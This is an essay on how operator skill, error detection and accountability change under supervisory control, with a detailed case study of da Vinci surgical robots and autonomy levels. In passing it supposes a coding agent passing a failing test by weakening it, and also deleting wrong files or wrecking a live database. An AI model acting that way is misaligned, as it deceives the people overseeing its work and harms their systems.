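# How operator skill and accountability change when experts specify goals instead of controlling by hand

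## From moving the controls to stating the goal

Much skilled work that people once did by hand now consists partly of telling a machine what to do. An airline pilot enters a heading on a panel and the autopilot turns the aircraft. A surgeon approves a plan for reshaping a bone and a robot makes the cut. A programmer asks a coding agent (an AI system that reads and edits files, runs commands and tests its work to carry out an instruction) to repair a fault, and gets back a finished change some minutes later. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, have written about this shift since the 1960s, first in spacecraft and undersea vehicles, then in power stations and cockpits. They worry more about the person in charge than about machines performing badly, because someone who no longer carries out the work may be badly placed to notice when it goes wrong,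 stop it or answer for it afterwards.

### Three steps away from the hand

The shift starts from direct control, in which the operator makes every movement and sees or feels the effect at once. A surgeon cuts with a scalpel, a pilot moves a stick connected by cables to the control surfaces, and a programmer types each line.

Teleoperation is direct control at a distance. A machine copies the operator's movements and makes no decisions. In teleoperated surgery, the surgeon sits at a console and moves a pair of handles, and the instruments inside the patient follow. The surgeon is still operating, even though the phrase "robotic surgery" suggests something more independent. Teleoperated surgery therefore belongs to this step and serves as a baseline for the other cases.

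In older aircraft, the pilot's movements had a direct mechanical link to the movement of the plane. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, as Elish (2019) describes in *Moral Crumple Zones*, the pilot's inputs go to a computer, which controls the aircraft through hydraulic or electric actuators. An Airbus pilot who pushes the stick to the left is normally asking for a rate of roll, and the computer works out how far each control surface must move to produce it, within limits that depend on which set of flight control laws is in force. Elish calls this the complete automation of flight controls, which is an overstatement, because the autopilot is a separate system and the pilot still steers from second to second when it is off.

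In specification, the operator stops steering and instead states a goal, plan, mode or limit, and the system chooses or computes the steps. A pilot who sets the autopilot to descend to 5,000 feet leaves the pitch of the nose to it. A programmer who asks a coding agent to make a failing test pass leaves it to pick which files to open and what to change. The programmer's request leaves much more open, because the autopilot follows fixed rules towards a number, while the agent may take a route the programmer never thought of, including a bad one such as weakening the test.

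The border between fly-by-wire and specification is blurry. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, gave a strict and a broad definition of supervising a machine. In the strict sense, the computer has its own sensors and acts on new information under a blanket authorisation, with occasional adjustment from the person. In the broad sense, the computer only has to turn the operator's commands into detailed control actions. A fly-by-wire computer meets the broad definition and part of the strict one, since it uses its own sensors to hold the rate of roll that the pilot asked for. It lacks the blanket authorisation because the request for a roll ends when the pilot lets go of the stick, whereas an autopilot with a target altitude keeps descending while the pilot looks at something else. Sheridan and Hennessy add that operators may not know which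 arrangement they are in, because they see and act through the computer either way.

A scale from manual to autonomous describes control of a single task, so it fits a whole job poorly. The best-known scale, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 from a study of underwater robots, has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help, at level 5 it acts if the person approves, at level 6 it allows the person a limited time to veto, and at level 10 it ignores the person altogether. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, point out that the original table described "a single elemental decisive step" and that later writers stretched it to cover whole jobs. A car that can follow an empty road but cannot cope with traffic is fully autonomous if the task is following an empty road, but only partly so if the task is driving. The three steps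 likewise describe only how a person controls one task at one moment. An airline pilot, for example, may move between fly-by-wire and specification several times in a flight.

### Supervisory control

Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the standard description of what operators do when they specify goals instead of controlling by hand. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, trace his interest to spaceflight. Signals to a distant craft take minutes or hours, so a controller on the ground cannot steer it in real time. Sheridan proposed dividing control between people on the ground and the systems on board. The human share is called supervisory control, by analogy with a manager who gives staff general directions and gets summaries back.

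Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five roles. The supervisor first plans, which includes setting subgoals and deciding what the computer should handle. Instructing follows, which means putting the plan into a form the computer can carry out. The supervisor then monitors the work and makes small adjustments, interrupts the automatic operation when necessary, and learns from the experience to plan better. For a programmer with a coding agent, this would mean deciding which fault to fix and what must stay untouched, writing the instruction, following the agent's log, stopping the agent when it starts editing the wrong folder, and writing a better instruction next time. Monitoring and adjusting form a quick loop, intervening leads back to instructing after a longer interval, and learning takes longest to feed back into planning. Sheridan's own short statement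 in *Automation* lists diagnosis as a separate role between monitoring and intervening. The separation matters because a supervisor can know that something is wrong without knowing what it is.

The work becomes intermittent and relies more on thinking than on hand-eye coordination. It also comes to depend on the operator's trust in the system. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems, regardless of its actual reliability. An operator who trusts the system too little spends so long checking low-level functions that doing the job by hand would be quicker. Hawley and colleagues describe the opposite failure, automation bias, in which people who rely on automatic decisions pay less attention to information that contradicts those decisions.

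### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge of University College London gave the classic account of why this job is hard to do well. The five-page paper deals mainly with industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

She begins with designers who think of the operator as unreliable. They automate everything they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Nobody selected these tasks to form a sensible job. They usually consist of watching the automatic system and, when it fails, either taking over or calling someone who can.

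Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. Experienced operators move a process smoothly to a new level with very few adjustments. Beginners overshoot, and the output swings around the target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may have become a beginner again. When the process responds oddly, he also cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his own action.

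The knowledge behind the skill also weakens. People recall best what they use often, and Bainbridge argued that operators develop knowledge of how a process behaves only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. Classroom teaching alone does not replace this experience. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not have.

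A person controlling by hand also keeps in mind a current picture of the situation, made up of recent predictions and decisions about where the process is heading and what to do next. This picture takes time to build, so manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over from an automatic system in a hurry doesn't have that time and acts on very little information, even though he is taking over because something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling. These rare, hard cases need an operator who is more skilled and less busy than average, but automation has left one who is less skilled and busier.

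Operators struggle to monitor an automated process. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments, going back to 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators write a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when the alarm system itself has failed. More fundamentally, the owners installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and considers more factors, so no person can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, until the fault is too large to control.

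Bainbridge called this a paradox because automation gives the operator a task that only someone in hands-on control could do. The most successful systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training, since their operators so rarely have to step in.

Bainbridge's argument rests on observations of uneven strength, and some of the studies she cites point the other way. In one, people did better by hand when they had a single control loop to manage, but better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. In another, pilots planned more deeply during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was flying, presumably because they had time to think. Automation can therefore help people handle a hard case as well as leave them less prepared for it. How much practice people lose also depends on how they use the machine. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift,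 or simulator practice where that was not possible. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to keep the operators from switching the process to manual.

### Noticing an error and stepping in

When surgeons, pilots or programmers state goals instead of controlling by hand, the main questions are whether they detect errors, whether they can intervene in time, and who is accountable for the result.

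Errors are harder to detect under specification partly because there are more kinds of them. The system may fail to do what the operator asked. There are also specification errors, in which the system does exactly what the operator asked but the request was mistaken, or fills a gap in the request in a way the operator never meant. A mode error is an action that would be right in one setting of the system but is wrong in the current one, as when a driver presses the accelerator with the car in reverse. Specification and mode errors may not trigger an alarm, because no component has failed. Bainbridge noted that people working by hand often see the results within a few seconds and correct their own mistakes. They make the same types of mistake when setting up automatic equipment, but may never get that feedback.

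Intervention has a condition that one can write as a sum:

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act < time to irreversible harm

Both times are measured from the moment the error takes effect. Suppose a coding agent begins deleting the wrong files and needs 20 seconds to finish. A programmer who looks up after 10 seconds, takes 15 to understand what is happening and 2 to press stop is 7 seconds too late. If a good backup exists, the deletion is reversible, and the same programmer has plenty of time.

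The problems Bainbridge describes lengthen every term on the left. Monotony delays noticing, the missing picture of the situation delays diagnosis, and faded skill slows the action. She also sorted remedies by the speed of failure. If operators can leave a process alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening, they can shut it down by hand. A process that fails within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. For failures at speeds between these, operators may gain time by practising responses on a simulator until they can do them without thinking. An aircraft is an awkward case because nobody can switch it off in the air. Software is often easier because its designers can increase the right-hand side with backups, an undo function or a pause before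 anything destructive.

Having enough time does not guarantee a rescue. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours. Early on, the operators believed too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps that were still supplying it.

### Who answers for the result

"Responsible" has several meanings, and people arguing about machines often confuse them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) separates causal, moral and role responsibility. For professionals working under licences and regulations, it helps to treat role responsibility as part of legal responsibility. Causal responsibility concerns whose acts or omissions contributed to the outcome. Legal responsibility concerns what a court or regulator can hold someone to, and the standard varies. *Meaningful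 Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) notes that some civil liability requires only fairly simple causal control over events, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Moral responsibility concerns whom others may fairly blame or ask for an account. A person can have one kind of responsibility without the others. For example, a US aviation regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot handles, but that rule does not settle what caused a crash or whether the pilot deserves blame.

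Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can leave nobody to hold responsible. His premise is that responsibility requires control: a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose among alternatives. A maker normally passes control to the user through an operating manual that describes what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias gives the example of a vehicle on Mars that a technician steers from Earth with a signal delay of 20 minutes. In a sandstorm, it falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society absorbs the loss as an accident. In a second version, the vehicle steers itself, learning from its own video images which ground is easy to cross, and again falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that led there. The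 programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. Neither could predict or control what happened, so neither can be held responsible, and this is the responsibility gap. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face the gap.

This reasoning applies to fewer systems than people sometimes suppose. An autopilot that follows fixed rules does not produce a gap of this kind, because its designers wrote the rules that determine its behaviour. Coding agents are harder to classify. The language model inside one does not usually keep learning as it works, but its makers still cannot list in advance what it will do. Whether such an agent produces a gap then depends largely on how specific foresight has to be. Matthias dismissed statistical knowledge of a machine's failure rate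 as unhelpful in settling responsibility, which seems too hasty. A programmer who gives an agent access to a live database may be unable to foresee the particular command that wrecks it, yet know that agents sometimes run destructive commands. People commonly hold one another accountable for risks they could foresee only in that general way.

Elish studied who gets blamed after accidents and found that it was often someone who had too little control to deserve all of the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. At Three Mile Island, one of her main cases, a relief valve had jammed open. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from a misleading reading.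 Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running. Newspapers reported human error. Elish grants that the operators' actions made matters worse, but she criticizes the coverage for not looking beyond them.

Elish also describes the limits of her idea. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to the machine and its manufacturer. The publicity came after months of inquiry, and the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. Elish is writing about public perception, mainly in the United States, and does not address theories of legal liability. Her idea is compatible with Matthias's, since when no one clearly deserves the blame, it can more easily fall on whoever was nearest.

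Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask what a system would need for responsibility to stay with people. They start from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which many governments and campaigners had called for "meaningful human control" without defining it. They argue that having a human in the loop is not enough if that person merely presses a button when a light comes on, or cannot understand what the system is capable of. They propose two necessary conditions.

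The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. An image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies failed this condition because it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It gave good results for the wrong reason and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The tracing condition requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation who had a proper understanding of the system. That person need not be in control at the final moment. A drunk driver may be incapable when he crashes, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Similarly, a pilot who failed to check a system beforehand may be responsible for being stuck with it later. If the pilot did check, responsibility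 may go back to the designers.

By this test, a programmer who approves an agent's every action without understanding any of them is present but has little control. The tracking condition leaves a large question open, as its authors accept, because somebody still has to decide whose reasons are relevant. A system can also pass both tests while serving a bad goal.

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI produces too many responsible people. He means responsibility in the sense of answerability, the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to those it has harmed. He holds that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if they were not at fault. His model is a lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but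 it would be callous of him to dismiss the death as misfortune, and the parents are entitled to hear from him. If the lorry drives itself, the software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and user have all played a part, so Kiener considers many people answerable, whereas Matthias found no one who was.

The reply is strong against Matthias, who counted the ability to explain one's intentions and beliefs when asked as one form of responsibility. It is weaker on blame. Kiener separates answerability from blame and from strict liability, the legal rule under which a person may have to pay or face punishment whatever their state of mind. He allows that an answerable person can escape blame by showing due care. Everyone in the chain might show it, and then nobody would be to blame for the harm, though many people would have to explain it. Other philosophers reject his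 account of the lorry driver, holding that people are answerable only for what reflects their own judgement. Kiener offers his view as the best explanation of what the driver owes the family, and says the argument is not conclusive.

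## Teleoperated surgery: the surgeon still moves the instruments

The da Vinci system, from the Californian company Intuitive Surgical, is the best-known surgical robot and comes close to pure teleoperation. Surgeons first used it in 1997, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it for certain operations in 2000 and for removing the prostate in 2001. *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (Owens, 2017), a Washington Supreme Court opinion, put the da Vinci's share of US prostate removals at about 84%. Merely putting this machine between the surgeon and the work changes a good deal. The surgeon loses the sense of touch, sits away from the patient and no longer needs a second surgeon's hands.

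### How the robot works

The surgeon works at a console in the operating room, holding a controller in each hand and viewing a magnified, three-dimensional image from a camera inside the patient. A cart beside the operating table has arms that hold the camera and the instruments, which enter the body through tubes in small incisions. When the surgeon's wrist turns, the tip of the instrument turns with it. The tips can bend like wrists, unlike the straight tools of laparoscopy (ordinary keyhole surgery). An assistant stays at the table to change instruments and help the surgeon.

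The computer alters the surgeon's movements in two ways. Motion scaling shrinks them, so at a ratio of three to one, moving the hand three centimetres moves the instrument's tip by one. Tremor filtering removes the hand's small, fast shaking and passes on the slower movement. The computer does not choose where to cut, whereas a robot that carries out a plan partly does. Specification errors are also very unlikely, because the surgeon doesn't give the machine a goal that it could carry out wrongly. If the instrument goes to the wrong place, the surgeon usually sees it happen.

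The computer can, however, interrupt the operation. When it detects a fault it cannot clear, it puts the robot into a safe state, and the team must restart the robot or finish without it.

### Sight in place of touch

Until 2024 the da Vinci gave the surgeon's hands no sense of the force at the instrument tip. A surgeon pulling on tissue by hand can feel it tighten before it tears, but a surgeon at the console had to rely on seeing it. *Force in robotic thoracic surgery* (Kneuertz, Mostellar and colleagues, 2025) describes how surgeons develop "visual haptics", the ability to judge force from the way tissue reacts. This works less well when the pull is steady or the tissue is already under tension, because there is little movement to see. Practice helps. In a simulated suturing exercise cited in the paper, experts used less force than novices and intermediates. However, the review *Tactile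 Perception Technologies and Their Applications in Minimally Invasive Surgery* cites research on needle and thread in which visual cues made up for only part of the missing force feedback.

Some errors also happen where the surgeon is not looking. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instrument with damaged insulation, which can burn tissue some distance from where the surgeon is working. It adds that a surgeon at a console may be slower to recognise bleeding or a perforated organ.

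The da Vinci 5, which Intuitive launched in 2024, restores part of the surgeon's lost sense of touch. Sensors in some of its instruments measure how hard the tip pushes or pulls, and the hand controllers push back in proportion. The surgeon can set this force feedback to low, medium or high, or switch it off. Kneuertz and colleagues analysed the robots' records of 444 chest operations by 73 US surgeons in the first 13 months. The median force was 1.79 newtons with feedback off, 1.67 on low, 1.45 on medium and 1.32 on high. (One newton is roughly the weight of a small apple.) Forces above 6.5 newtons were very rare at every setting, and rarer at higher settings.

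Force was about a quarter lower with feedback on high than with it off, but feedback may not have caused all of the difference. The surgeons chose their own settings, so those who chose high may already have been gentler, or may have used it for more delicate work. Intuitive supplied the data and employed some of the authors. A bench experiment gives more direct evidence that feedback reduces force. Twenty-eight surgeons worked on an artificial organ made from plant material. With feedback on high rather than off, their peak force was 36% lower when they held tissue aside, 41% lower when they dissected and 55% lower when they sutured.

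Nobody yet knows how this affects patients, and Kneuertz and colleagues had no data on outcomes. They take some reassurance from the fact that average forces in their data stayed below 2 newtons with feedback on medium and high, because in an experiment on dogs, grip forces above that level damaged the lung and liver more than other organs. The comparison is weak because the da Vinci figures exclude grip force. *Quantitative analysis of da Vinci 5 force feedback technology*, a pilot study of rectal surgery, reports a much larger effect, with the median peak force for one type of forceps falling from 36.19 to 10.06 newtons, but it had few operations with feedback off for comparison. Kneuertz and colleagues also say the system does not quantify force above 6.5 newtons, so the two sets of figures may not measure the same thing.

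These results suggest that surgeons had been pulling harder than they meant to and eased off once they could feel the force. If so, even experts had repeatedly missed this small error when relying on sight alone. The surgeons in the chest study had previously performed a median of 592 da Vinci operations.

### Getting back to the patient by hand

The surgeon at the console already has control, so a drastic intervention means abandoning the robot and operating by hand through a large incision, which is called conversion to open surgery. Bleeding that the surgeon cannot control or an equipment failure may make this necessary. A cardiac arrest may also force the team to remove the robot, though not necessarily to open the patient.

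Before anyone can fully access the patient, the team must undock the robot by taking out the instruments, detaching the arms and moving the cart away. Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026), in *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, asked 52 members of robotic operating teams from ten countries how to do this in an emergency, and put statements to them until at least 80% agreed. The surgeon declares the emergency aloud and names the arms to remove, and the team repeats the order back. If there is time for a full sequence, the team straightens the instruments, frees them from the tissue and withdraws them before detaching the arms. The surgeon, who has been sitting outside the sterile area, scrubs and comes to the table.

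The hardest decision is what to do with an arm that is holding a bleeding vessel closed. The panel agreed unanimously that the arm should stay in place until the team controls the bleeding with a laparoscopic instrument or through an open incision. Leaving it there gives the team more time to act before the harm becomes irreversible.

When there is no such time, much depends on who is at the table. The panel agreed that a bedside assistant with the training may open the abdomen and pack it to slow the bleeding before the surgeon has scrubbed. Circulating staff drive the cart away, and the anaesthetist leads any resuscitation. The panel had only two anaesthetists and nobody whose main role was scrub nurse or circulating nurse, so mostly surgeons decided what these people should do. Only 28 of the 52 knew that their unit had a formal protocol, although 35 had been through at least one emergency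 undocking.

Undocking itself can be quick. Hübler, Hensel and colleagues staged cardiac arrests on a mannequin in real operating rooms in Dresden (*Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, 2026). Teams undocked a da Vinci in 20.8 seconds on average, whereas the same staff had needed four minutes in routine operations. Undocking Hugo, a Medtronic robot whose arms are mounted separately, took 41 seconds. Across both robots, the time from arrest to first chest compression fell from 58 seconds in the first round to 32 in the third, which came unannounced three to five months later.

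These drills did not include opening the abdomen or finding the source of a bleed. Ryan and colleagues assumed three minutes for the whole interval from declaring an emergency to reaching the patient, but only to calculate the size of a future trial. Rehearsal seems to shorten this interval. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* (Mahendran, Turpin and colleagues, 2024) describes 20 simulated conversions during prostate removal, over which teams cut their time by 55.2%. Most errors came from doing steps in the wrong order.

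Conversion also requires a surgeon who can do the open operation, and surgeons get fewer chances to learn it. *Case Log Trends of Graduating Obstetrics and Gynecology Residents* covers US residents (qualified doctors training in a specialty) who finished between 2018 and 2024. They took part in about as many hysterectomies as before, but fewer of these were done through an open abdominal incision. *Evaluation of robotic exposure among gynecological surgeons* reports that trainees in Ireland in 2021 were less confident about performing abdominal hysterectomies than those in 2014. Established surgeons are specialising too. *Surgeon practice variation drives disposable supply cost in inguinal hernia repair* describes a health system in which robotic repair rose from 8.7% in 2017 to 66.0% in 2024, largely displacing laparoscopic repair. In that system, 62% of the surgeons used only one approach.

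Robots are not the only reason surgeons get less practice at open surgery, because laparoscopy was replacing it before robots arrived. They may also reduce the need to convert to open surgery. *Comparing the Oncologic and Surgical Outcomes of Laparoscopic Versus Robotic Rectal Cancer* reviews two trials of rectal surgery. Surgeons converted 8.1% of robotic operations and 12.2% of laparoscopic ones in the first trial, and 1.7% and 3.9% in the second. Only the second difference was statistically significant. Fewer conversions are good for patients but leave surgeons with less practice for those that remain, much as Bainbridge found with reliable process plants. The decline in practice is well documented. It is reasonable to fear that conversions now go worse as a result, but none of these studies measured that.

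### Trainees who watch

In a traditional open operation, the senior surgeon needs someone to hold tissue aside, clear blood and cut sutures. A resident who does these jobs well gets harder ones. The da Vinci robot removes much of this need because one person at the console controls the camera and all the robotic instruments. A resident can still take a turn, but if the robot has only one console, the senior surgeon must give up the controls entirely.

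Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2018) examined how robotic surgery affects surgical training. He observed robotic and traditional surgery at five sites over two years and ran a separate interview study at 13 leading US teaching hospitals. Residents learned open surgery as intended, by gradually taking on more of the work, but this approach largely failed in robotic surgery because they had so little to do. In an interview with UC Santa Barbara, his university, Beane said that residents get "ten to twenty times less practice".

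A minority of residents became competent by methods that their profession discouraged or prohibited. They specialised in robotic surgery as medical students, at the expense of their general education. They rehearsed for hundreds of hours on simulators and with recordings, when they were supposed to learn in the operating room. They also found chances to struggle through parts of live operations with little expert supervision. Beane called this "shadow learning". It produced some capable surgeons, but it is a poor way to train a profession, because few residents could do it and those who did were struggling while they operated on patients.

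More recent figures are less bleak, at least for senior residents. Yoder, Elson and colleagues (2024), in *Residents underestimate their robotic performance*, used the robot's log to measure how long residents at a programme in Cincinnati spent at the controls. In 66 operations, the residents typically guessed that they had done between 26% and 50% of the case, while the log showed between 51% and 75%. Junior residents did no more than a quarter. These figures cannot overturn Beane's findings, because they come from one programme and only from operations with two consoles, senior residents did 58 of the 66, and time at the controls can overstate how much of the operation a slow operator did.

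The second console is the main technical remedy. Teacher and trainee see the same image and can pass control between them without leaving their seats. *Overview of dual console robotic training for surgical residents* (Rahul, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 studies of it. In one, surgeons in advanced training spent about 26 minutes longer at the controls during a hysterectomy with a second console, and performed more of the steps. Complications occurred in 10.2% of the dual-console operations and 5.2% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 126 patients the study was too small to rule out a real one. A larger study of prostate removal found fewer complications with two consoles, but it compared past records, so the surgeons' growing experience may explain part of the improvement. The only randomised trial, in which medical students tied knots on a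 simulator, found no significant difference in speed.

Many trainees have no access to this equipment. In an Italian survey of trainees and young surgeons, *Robotic surgery across surgical specialties*, 45.6% of respondents had a dual console at their hospital. *Robotic thoracic surgery training in the UK and Republic of Ireland* found that 9 of 58 chest surgery trainees whose departments used robots had a structured robotic training programme. Trainees reported a median of five hours on a simulator.

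*Balancing the scales* reports that nine of the 19 residents who answered a follow-up survey after completing a robotic curriculum said their skill had since declined. The most common explanation was a lack of robotic cases. Simulators and second consoles can prepare residents to operate, but supervising surgeons still have to hand over the controls often enough for residents to keep their skill.

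### What the accident reports can tell

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) is the largest study of problems in robotic surgery. It covers 10,624 reports about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, taken from an FDA database of suspected problems with medical devices. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations over the same years.

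The researchers divided the reported injuries and deaths by the number of operations and got about 83 per 100,000. They treat this as a lower bound, and the true rate may be much higher. Reported malfunctions equaled 0.46% of operations, while studies at individual hospitals had found an average of 3%. Reports of broken instruments jumped after the middle of 2012, when the manufacturer changed its reporting practice, and publicity about the robot's safety in 2013 may have prompted more reports. The number of operations was itself estimated from the manufacturer's reports. The database has no comparable count for surgery without a robot, so it cannot be used to tell which is safer.

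A report of a death does not mean that the robot caused it. For the 86 deaths the researchers reviewed by hand, the reports attributed half to the inherent risks of surgery and 7% to mistakes by the surgeon or staff, and gave no cause for nearly a third. Most of these patients died after the operation.

The reports are more useful for learning how the equipment fails. In 14.7% of them, burnt or broken pieces of an instrument fell into the patient. In 10.5%, instruments sparked or their protective covers burned or tore. A further 10.1% concerned "unintended operation", a category that included reports of the robot moving on its own, as well as instruments that would not open or that the system failed to recognise.

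System errors and lost or blurred video made up 7.4% of the reports but 59% of the conversions to another technique. In one such case, an electronic part failed and the robot stopped with an unrecoverable error. The surgeon chose to have the camera worked by hand instead of converting, the operation ran very long, and the patient was injured. The researchers blamed a combination of the failed part, poor training for such faults and possibly the surgeon's decision. Judging when to give up on the robot was harder than noticing the failure, since a surgeon at the console can see at once that the robot has stopped.

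Later evidence from malpractice cases suggests a larger role for human error than the FDA reports do. Keenan and colleagues reviewed 61 US cases from 2006 to 2021. The most frequent claim was negligent surgery, at 82%, and they conclude that most claims concern human error. In the FDA reports, malfunctions played a part in 62% of the injuries that Alemzadeh and colleagues reviewed by hand. Both results partly reflect how the records are created. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the FDA reports, in a system meant for device problems, while a malpractice suit usually needs a person or a hospital to accuse. Neither source can show how often the surgeon, rather than the robot, is the cause.

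Defendants won 78% of the verdicts between 2014 and 2021. When patients win, the surgeon is not always solely liable. After one woman died from a bowel leak that the staff had missed, the surgeon bore 40% of the liability, a staffing agency 40% and the hospital 20%.

### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

In the best-known American lawsuit about the da Vinci surgical robot, nobody claimed that the robot had moved wrongly. Dr Scott Bildsten used it to remove Fred Taylor's prostate at Harrison Medical Center in Washington State in September 2008. Bildsten had 15 years' experience of the open operation and had done it between 80 and 100 times. He had done two operations with the robot, both supervised by an experienced surgeon, before he operated on Taylor unsupervised.

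Intuitive had advised surgeons to begin with simple cases, choosing patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier surgery on the lower abdomen, and to tilt the patient steeply head down. Taylor's index was 39, he had had three operations there, and Bildsten did not use the steep tilt because of Taylor's weight. Bildsten knew that Taylor was not an ideal candidate. During the operation, he found a tear in the wall of Taylor's rectum. He switched to open surgery, and another surgeon repaired the tear. Taylor suffered respiratory and kidney failure, became incontinent and could no longer walk unaided. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

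Taylor sued the surgeon, the surgeon's partner, their practice, the hospital and Intuitive. All but Intuitive settled before trial. The jury decided that the company had not been negligent in its warnings to Bildsten. The appeal was about whether Intuitive also had to warn the hospital that bought the robot.

Intuitive relied on the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a manufacturer meets its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who can weigh the risks for each patient. The Washington Supreme Court held that this did not excuse Intuitive from warning the hospital, Harrison. Harrison decided which surgeons could use the robot, and it had approved Bildsten after two supervised operations. Two other hospitals in the state required three and four, and experts testified that surgeons needed 150 to 250 operations before they were confident with the robot. A hospital that does not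 know a device's risks cannot set sensible requirements. Owens compared the robot to an aircraft, whose manufacturer supplies a manual to the airline as well as to the pilots. The court voted six to three, according to the Associated Press' *Justices*, to throw out the verdict and order a new trial. It also held that strict liability, not negligence, was the test for whether the warnings were adequate.

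Justice Madsen, dissenting, agreed that Intuitive owed the hospital a warning but thought only the hospital could sue for failure to give one. Taylor's widow had already settled with the hospital, and in Madsen's view she was now trying to recover from Intuitive for the hospital's poor vetting. In *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn*, Miller (2017), a law firm partner, called the decision an unwarranted expansion of the law. Madsen's objection about who may sue is serious, but the majority better explained how the risk arose, because only the hospital could keep a surgeon off the robot until he had more practice.

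The ruling did not excuse Bildsten. The court allowed a new jury to consider whether his negligence was a superseding cause, meaning a later act serious enough to release Intuitive from liability even if its warnings were inadequate. Owens noted that Bildsten had operated despite very specific warnings about patients like Taylor. The surgeon was therefore responsible for choosing the patient and judging his own readiness, as well as for moving the instruments. The court did not decide whether Intuitive should have trained him better. Taylor's side had argued at trial that the company had a duty to train, but did not bring that claim to the Supreme Court.

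## Surgical robots that carry out a plan

The da Vinci copies the surgeon's hand movements, but some surgical robots do the cutting themselves, following a plan that the surgeon has made or approved. With these robots, the surgeon can make a specification error, because the robot may carry out a bad plan perfectly. Robodoc, a hip surgery robot of the 1990s, milled the thigh bone to a plan based on a scan. The AquaBeam removes prostate tissue inside a line that the surgeon draws on an ultrasound image. SRT-H, an experimental system, follows short instructions in English and has done part of a gallbladder removal on pig organs.

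### Levels of autonomy

Researchers often grade surgical robots on a scale that Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed in 2017. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* describes the scale, which runs from level 0 (no autonomy) to level 5 (full autonomy). At level 1, the robot assists while the surgeon keeps continuous control. At level 2, it carries out a task the surgeon has handed over. At level 3, it also draws up a plan for the individual patient, which the surgeon approves. A level 4 robot would perform most of an operation, making its own decisions under a surgeon's supervision, and a level 5 robot would need no surgeon.

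Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, used levels 1 to 5 to classify the surgical robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. Of the 49 they found, 42 (86%) were at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher. The percentage is of models, so a robot that few hospitals own counts as much as the da Vinci. Other writers number the levels differently, and assign level 0 to largely the same machines that Lee and colleagues put at level 1. *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* puts the da Vinci at level 0, together with open surgery, and *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems there.

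Levels 2 and 3 differ in who writes the plan. Lee and colleagues put the AquaBeam at level 2, because the surgeon maps the tissue to remove, and the TSolution One, a descendant of Robodoc, at level 3, because its software designs the procedure. During the cutting, both machines move the cutter while the surgeon watches. A robot's level is therefore a poor guide to whether the surgeon would catch a mistake. Lee and colleagues also warn that the level does not measure risk, which depends on the operation.

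Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data in their FDA records. The agency cleared 44 of the 49 through a route in which the maker must show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For robots at levels 2 and 3, the main safeguard is that the surgeon must review the automated action and decide whether to go ahead. Lee and colleagues think this may be adequate for current machines but not for more autonomous ones.

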